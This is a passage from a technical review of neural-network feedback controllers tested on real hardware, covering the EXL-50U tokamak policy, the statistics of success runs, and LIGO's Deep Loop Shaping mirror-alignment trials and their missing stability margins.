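Margins would be unusually easy to calculate here. Without integral action, the policy has one input, one output and no memory. However many units the network has, it amounts to a single curve of voltage against position. Xing and colleagues also had a suitable linear model, because they had reduced the plant to two states for the LQR design:

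$$G(s) = \frac{k}{(s-p_1)(s-p_2)}.$$

Here $p_1 > 0$ is the growth rate, and $p_2 < 0$ describes a motion that dies out. If the curve has slope $K$ at the operating point, with the sign chosen so that the voltage pushes the plasma back, the loop transfer function is $KG$. Without delay, the closed loop is stable exactly when

$$Kk > p_1|p_2| \qquad\text{and}\qquad |p_2| > p_1.$$

The first condition gives the lower gain limit. An engineer could calculate the phase and delay margins from the same $K$ and $G$, then repeat the calculation for steeper parts of the curve and for other discharges.

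The second condition doesn't depend on the policy. If the growth rate exceeds $|p_2|$, no controller that uses only the present position can stabilize this model, even with an integral term added. PID and LQR still can, because they also respond to the plasma's velocity. Xing and colleagues don't state the values of $p_1$ and $p_2$, so the published results don't show how close EXL-50U's plasmas come to this limit. It would be natural to check this before using the policy on more elongated plasmas. The paper also doesn't make clear whether the policy used on the machine included integral action, which anyone calculating a margin would need to know.

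### What a run of successes shows

Suppose that each takeover fails with the same probability $p$, independently of the others. The probability of $n$ successes in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that is still consistent with the record at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

$$p_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Trials without a failure | Highest consistent failure rate |
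|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

Ten successes are thus consistent with a policy that fails in one takeover out of four. When all $n$ trials succeed and $n$ is large, the upper limit on the failure rate is close to $3/n$, so reducing it by a factor of ten takes about ten times as many trials. A single failure raises the limit considerably. If the MAST Upgrade trials count as one failure in four, the failure rate could be as high as 75 per cent.

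The limit applies to trials of the same length. Ten windows of 200 milliseconds total 2 seconds of control. If the risk were constant over time, a policy that failed in 26 per cent of 200-millisecond windows would lose 78 per cent of plasmas within one second.

The policy's record is not directly comparable with that of the earlier series of EXL-50U discharges. Vertical instability ended 29 per cent of discharges in that series, and if each takeover had carried the same risk, ten successes in a row would have had a probability of only about 3 per cent. But a takeover covers a short part of a discharge and happens only if PID has already brought the plasma safely to that point, so the policy's record excludes discharges that PID loses early. A fair comparison would assign whole discharges to PID or the policy at random and count the losses under each.

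### Why shots on one machine are not independent

Shots on one tokamak share sensor calibration, power supplies, computing delay and vessel, and usually have a similar plasma scenario. If the weights are fixed, they also share the same policy. The seven scored EXL-50U discharges have shot numbers between 20150 and 20179, so they probably came from one session or a few close together.

Suppose the growth rate is low enough for the policy in half of all sessions and too high in the other half. Ten shots in a favourable session would all succeed, yet the policy would fail in half of future sessions. The ten shots count as a single trial of how the policy performs across sessions, and one success is consistent with failure rates of up to 95 per cent.

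Whether a loop is stable depends mainly on its gain, delay and growth rate, so repeating a discharge with these unchanged will usually give the same result. Repetition shows that the first success wasn't luck, but not how much the growth rate could rise before the policy fails. Developers can also distort the count of successes by revising a policy after a bad shot or publishing only representative shots. A team can avoid this by fixing the policy and the definition of failure in advance and reporting every attempt.

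Varied shots are more informative than repeated ones. Switching off DIII-D's vertical loop tested something that ten more shots with the loop running would not have. Cruz and colleagues needed only two discharges to find the limits of two classical controllers on TCV. Engineers could also measure a policy's margins with small test signals, without losing a plasma. A measured delay margin of, say, 2 milliseconds would let them judge whether a slower computer or an extra filter was safe, which they can't do from a count of successful shots.

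### The case for hardware trials

The developers' best argument is that a trial tests the real plant, which no proof does. It includes the actual vessel currents, power supplies, sensor errors and computing delays, as well as effects that nobody thought to model. In the trials described here, the X-point error on DIII-D did not appear in two simulators, and the loss of shape control on MAST Upgrade did not appear in simulation either. On EXL-50U, only data from the machine showed that the model's position signal needed a correction of more than a factor of two.

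It can also be reasonable to test a policy on hardware long before anyone can certify it, provided that a failure would do little harm. Subbotin and colleagues tested their policy at the end of discharges, after other experiments had finished, and the EXL-50U policies ran in set windows with PID control available. Classical tokamak controllers usually enter service without a certificate too, so it would be unfair to require one only for neural networks.

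Xing and colleagues conclude that their results support using the policy as the primary controller on EXL-50U. The evidence is good enough for that use during short windows in familiar plasmas, with PID ready to take over. It is much weaker for whole discharges, because tracking deteriorated as the plasma current ramped down and nobody has published the policy's stability margins. ITER can tolerate only a few of the worst losses of vertical control, so even 300 independent successes would not establish a low enough failure rate for it.

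## Hardware trials outside fusion: the LIGO mirror controller and others

A neural policy has also stabilized mirrors at the LIGO observatory in Livingston, Louisiana, which detects gravitational waves by measuring tiny changes in the length of two 4-kilometre arms. The policy's developers published the margins of the linear controller it replaced, so this trial can be compared with classical control more directly than most of the tokamak trials can.

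### The alignment loop and its unstable mode

In each arm, laser light bounces between two 40-kilogram mirrors that hang from four-stage pendulums. If one mirror tilts, the beam lands off centre on the other, and the pressure of the light twists it. In what LIGO's engineers call the hard mode, this coupling acts as a spring. *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping* (Buchli, Tracey and colleagues, 2025) gives parameters for LIGO that imply this spring is almost ten times as stiff as the suspension. It raises the calculated frequency of the mode from 0.57 to 1.86 hertz.

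The measured plant has an unstable resonance at about 2.3 hertz. Unless a controller damps them, the mirrors swing back and forth with growing amplitude, whereas a plasma drifts away in one direction. The resonance frequency also changes during operation because the mirrors absorb about a millionth of the light and warm up. This changes their radii of curvature, which are about 2 kilometres, by up to 15 metres. A 15-metre change in both mirrors shifts the calculated frequency by 6 to 8 per cent, and the temperature takes hours to settle.

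The controller must damp this mode and suppress ground motion below about 3 hertz. It must also avoid moving the mirrors between 10 and 30 hertz, where LIGO looks for mergers of heavy black holes. In that band the angle sensor's output is almost entirely noise, which the loop passes to the mirrors through the complementary sensitivity $T$. The beam typically lands about a millimetre off centre, so a tilt of $10^{-16}$ radians changes the arm length by $10^{-19}$ metres, about as much as a loud gravitational wave does.

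Buchli and colleagues aimed to keep the alignment error below 250 nanoradians (rms) and the control noise in the observation band ten times lower than the limit set by quantum fluctuations in the light's pressure.

### A linear controller with little phase margin

After more than a decade of refinement, LIGO's hand-designed linear controller has a gain margin of 6 dB and a phase margin of about 15 to 20 degrees. The gain margin matches the aerospace standard, but the phase margin is less than half the required 45 degrees. The X-29, which needed an exemption, had a phase margin of 35 degrees. LIGO's small phase margin also means that its symmetric disk margin can be no higher than about 0.26 to 0.35.

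The phase margin is small because the noise requirement is strict. The command has to fall by more than 200 dB per decade, or by a factor of more than 100,000 between 3 and 10 hertz, and every filter that steepens the fall adds phase lag at lower frequencies. For example, a first-order low-pass filter at 10 hertz would reduce the noise at 20 hertz by a factor of only 2.2, but it would add 17 degrees of lag at 3 hertz, near the loop's highest crossover frequency. That would use up most or all of the phase margin.

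LIGO's engineers prefer a reliable controller to a quieter one, because losing control can interrupt observing for 30 to 90 minutes while they bring the instrument back into operation. They nevertheless run this loop with a smaller margin than an aircraft standard requires. To match existing practice here, a neural policy would therefore need at least the margins of the controller it replaces, but not aerospace margins.

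### Training with rewards computed from frequency filters

Buchli and colleagues call their method Deep Loop Shaping. It works as follows:

1. They measured the plant's frequency response with the linear controller running, by adding random noise to the actuator command. They then fitted a linear model with one input and one output.
2. They trained the policy on this model, driven by simulated ground motion and sensor noise. At the start of each run, the simulator drew the frequency of the unstable mode from a range of about 20 per cent either side of its nominal value and multiplied the noise by a factor between 1 and 5.
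3. Filters split the simulated signals into frequency bands. A low-pass filter measured the alignment error, and band-pass filters measured the command in the observation band and at higher frequencies.
4. A smooth function turned each filter's output into a score between 0 and 1. The reward at each step was the product of the scores.

Because the scores are multiplied, the policy cannot make up for one bad score with several good ones. If three scores are 0.95 and the fourth is 0.05, their average is 0.73 but their product is 0.04.

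Each training run lasted 1,024 seconds, or about 2,400 swings of the unstable mode, so even slow instabilities had time to appear. The discount factor gave the reward an effective horizon of about 4 seconds, or nine swings. No score measured a stability margin, and the randomization did not include the loop gain or the delay. Training directly rewarded the policy for tolerating a shifted resonance, but not for tolerating a weaker actuator or a slower computer.

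The policy reads the last second of data, as 256 samples, and has no other memory. Buchli and colleagues chose a network without internal memory partly to limit how much it could learn about long-term effects that exist only in the simulator. The policy's last layer limits the command to 2,700 counts, LIGO's digital units.

Before a trial, the team tested each candidate policy on plants and disturbances outside the training conditions. They multiplied the ground motion by up to ten, shifted the frequencies of several modes, and added steps, impulses, short oscillating bursts and extra delay. They also converted the network into C code with fixed memory and a predictable running time. Andric (2025), a member of the team, reports in the talk *Deep Loop Shaping* that this code never crashed the real-time system. This supports the assumption, usual in stability proofs, that the controller runs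 as written.

### Two policies and two noise results

The team tested two policies at Livingston, each controlling the loop alone, and compared them with data recorded just before under the linear controller. The table converts the alignment errors to nanoradians using the team's estimated calibration.

| | 8 August 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy data analysed | 55 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
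| Command at 10–30 Hz, linear controller | 0.68 counts | 0.79 counts |
| Command at 10–30 Hz, policy | 0.16 counts | 0.025 counts |
| Reduction | 4-fold | 32-fold |
| Alignment error, linear controller | 28 nrad | 28 nrad |
| Alignment error, policy | 84 nrad | 83 nrad |

The December policy produced the published noise reduction of more than 30-fold, and up to 100-fold in parts of the band. The longest run, in August, used an earlier policy that reduced the noise only fourfold by the same measure, short of the tenfold improvement the team wanted.

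Both policies also let the mirrors move about three times as much as the linear controller did. This motion is within the 250-nanoradian target and may be a good trade, since the design was meant to reduce noise in the observation band. Reducing the error further would have raised the December policy's training reward only slightly, from about 0.94 at 83 nanoradians to about 0.96 at 28 nanoradians at the nominal noise level. The reward can't be the whole explanation, though, because the August policy had about the same error even though its reward penalized such errors more heavily.

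Above 0.1 hertz, the simulation matched the instrument well. It matched less well below that frequency because the model leaves out the upper stages of the suspension, which take over the slowest corrections. Above 5 hertz, the policy's output fluctuated more over time than the linear controller's. These fluctuations are too weak to matter now, but Buchli and colleagues warn that they could interfere with searches for gravitational waves if the detector became more sensitive.

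The trials didn't show that LIGO could detect more distant events with the policy running. Andric lists that as future work, along with replacing the controllers of the three other hard-mode loops.

### The linear controllers that the team rejected

Linear control can do better than the hand-designed controller, so Buchli and colleagues used convex optimization to search for linear digital filters that minimize both the alignment error and the noise in the observation band. They required a disk margin of at least 0.5, which for the symmetric disk guarantees 28 degrees of phase margin and stability when the gain is multiplied by any factor from 0.6 to 1.67. They also used the small-gain theorem to guarantee stability when the unstable resonance shifts by up to 20 per cent.

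In simulation, these controllers performed about as well overall as the neural policies. The December policy did better than linear filters with the same 256-sample history, without the auxiliary stabilizing controller that those filters relied on. The small-gain condition is conservative, so better linear designs may exist.

Andric says the project began with a proposal to use reinforcement learning to evade the fundamental limits of linear control. But if optimized linear controllers can achieve similar noise in simulation, much of the 30-fold reduction comes from better optimization rather than from the network's nonlinearity.

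The team nevertheless judged the optimized linear controllers unfit for the observatory, for two reasons. The controllers were open-loop unstable, so their output could grow uncontrollably if a sensor signal were lost. They also reacted very aggressively to disturbances. In a simulated burst close to the frequency of the unstable mode, the optimized controller issued large commands, while the policy responded gently and took longer to settle. Andric gives a different reason, that the linear controllers weren't robust to changes in the plant, but this is hard to reconcile with the paper's 20 per cent guarantee.

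Avoiding an unstable controller on an expensive instrument is reasonable. The aggressive response is a weaker objection, because the designers could have added a limit on the peak command for a given disturbance, which is also a convex constraint. The team rejected the controllers with a proven disk margin and deployed a policy without one. They judged the behaviour of the loop as a whole, relying mainly on simulations of bursts and shifted plants.

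### Margins of the learned policy

Buchli and colleagues state that their method, unlike traditional robust control, has no theoretical predictor of robustness. They publish no gain, phase, delay or disk margin for either policy.

Some tests of the LIGO controller come close to measuring a stability margin. In simulation, the policy was tested with added delays of up to 50 control steps, or about 0.2 seconds at its rate of 256 hertz. The longest delay corresponds to 160 degrees of phase lag at the frequency of the unstable mode. The paper doesn't report whether the policy lost control or, if it did, at what delay.

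Caltech Experimental Gravity's page *RL for classical feedback control in LIGO* claims that a learned controller kept more than 6 dB of gain margin and more than 30 degrees of phase margin. The controller it describes is a set of filters running at 16 kilohertz on the loop that measures the arm length, whereas Buchli and colleagues ran a neural network at 256 hertz on an alignment loop. These margins are therefore not good evidence about the policies tested at Livingston.

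The missing disk margin would be fairly easy to calculate. The policy reads only a fixed window of data, so differentiating it at rest gives an ordinary digital filter, and engineers could test that filter as they did the optimized linear controllers. The test also requires a model of the plant, which the team has published. A linear margin might still miss something, because the policy's output on the instrument was clearly nonlinear above about 2.5 hertz, just above the unstable mode. Engineers could check the margin by injecting noise while the policy is running, as they already do with the linear controller.

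### How much an hour on the instrument shows

The team ran each policy for limited periods. The April and August tests together lasted well over an hour, and Andric says most of the Livingston tests lasted about 15 minutes. Tracey and Buchli (2025), in *Using AI to perceive the universe in greater depth*, write that the controller keeps the observatory stable "over prolonged periods". In its announcement, LIGO (2025) more cautiously calls the method a proof of concept, says that it ran for only an hour and looks forward to longer tests.

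The announcement also includes a comment from Richard Murray, a co-author of *Feedback Systems* who did not work on the project. He commented on the method, not the length of the runs, and noted that a trained controller can exploit features of a system that classical designers wouldn't have considered. This helps only if the real plant has those features.

The 55-minute run in August was long enough for the unstable mode to complete about 7,600 swings, and for a deviation growing at only 0.01 per second to become enormous. The run is strong evidence that the August policy was stable under the conditions of that day. The 12.5 minutes in December are also enough to rule out all but very slow instabilities in the later policy.

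The record is much weaker evidence about reliability over months of observation. If losses of control occurred at random at a constant rate, 55 minutes without one would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with an average of one loss every 18 minutes. Changing conditions are a more realistic concern. The mirrors take hours to reach thermal equilibrium, so a one-hour run covers only part of the drift in the unstable mode. LIGO's linear controller also has to withstand rare events such as distant earthquakes, while Buchli and colleagues claim only that their controller is robust to normal seismic activity on the instrument.

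A useful next trial would run a fixed policy through a complete warm-up and several days with different seismic conditions. In November 2025, Andric still listed daily use and robust operation during high noise as future work. *Improving mirror stabilization control of a gravitational wave observatory*, the abstract of a later talk by Buchli, repeats the published results and mentions no further deployment.

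### The Caltech prototype and GEO600

The team first tested its method on a smaller instrument, Caltech's 40-metre prototype interferometer. A policy controlled the mirrors of the input mode cleaner, a ring of three mirrors that filters the laser beam. This is a multi-loop problem with several sensors and actuators. The policy reduced noise in the sensor signals between 8 and 20 hertz but didn't improve every signal at lower frequencies.

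Andric reports that a policy ran on the prototype for some hours and that the team, judging roughly by eye, found its performance steady. He also lists disturbances that a policy withstood, probably on the same instrument. The team switched sensors and a mirror actuator off and on, applied an actuator step that halved the transmitted light, banged on the vacuum chamber, and turned on the linear controller in parallel with the policy.

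These tests are more varied than any published from the Livingston runs. Running two controllers at once is particularly informative because it changes the loop's total gain and phase in a way the policy doesn't control. The result is close to a measured gain margin, but nobody has published the size of the change. Switching a sensor off is less informative about stability margins, since a plant that is stable without feedback will usually stay stable anyway.

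The results may not carry over to Livingston, because the mode cleaner circulates only about 500 watts of light, compared with 308 kilowatts in LIGO's arms. Light pressure creates LIGO's hard mode, and it is some 600 times weaker in the prototype. The prototype was a sensible, low-risk place to test the software and training method, but it couldn't reproduce the instability that makes the Livingston loop difficult.

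Researchers have also used neural networks at GEO600, a gravitational-wave detector in Germany. According to Buchli and colleagues, that earlier work on interferometer control aimed mainly to improve optical contrast, not closed-loop behaviour. Its success is evidence that a network can run usefully on such an instrument, but it gives little information about how much gain, phase or delay error a learned controller can tolerate.
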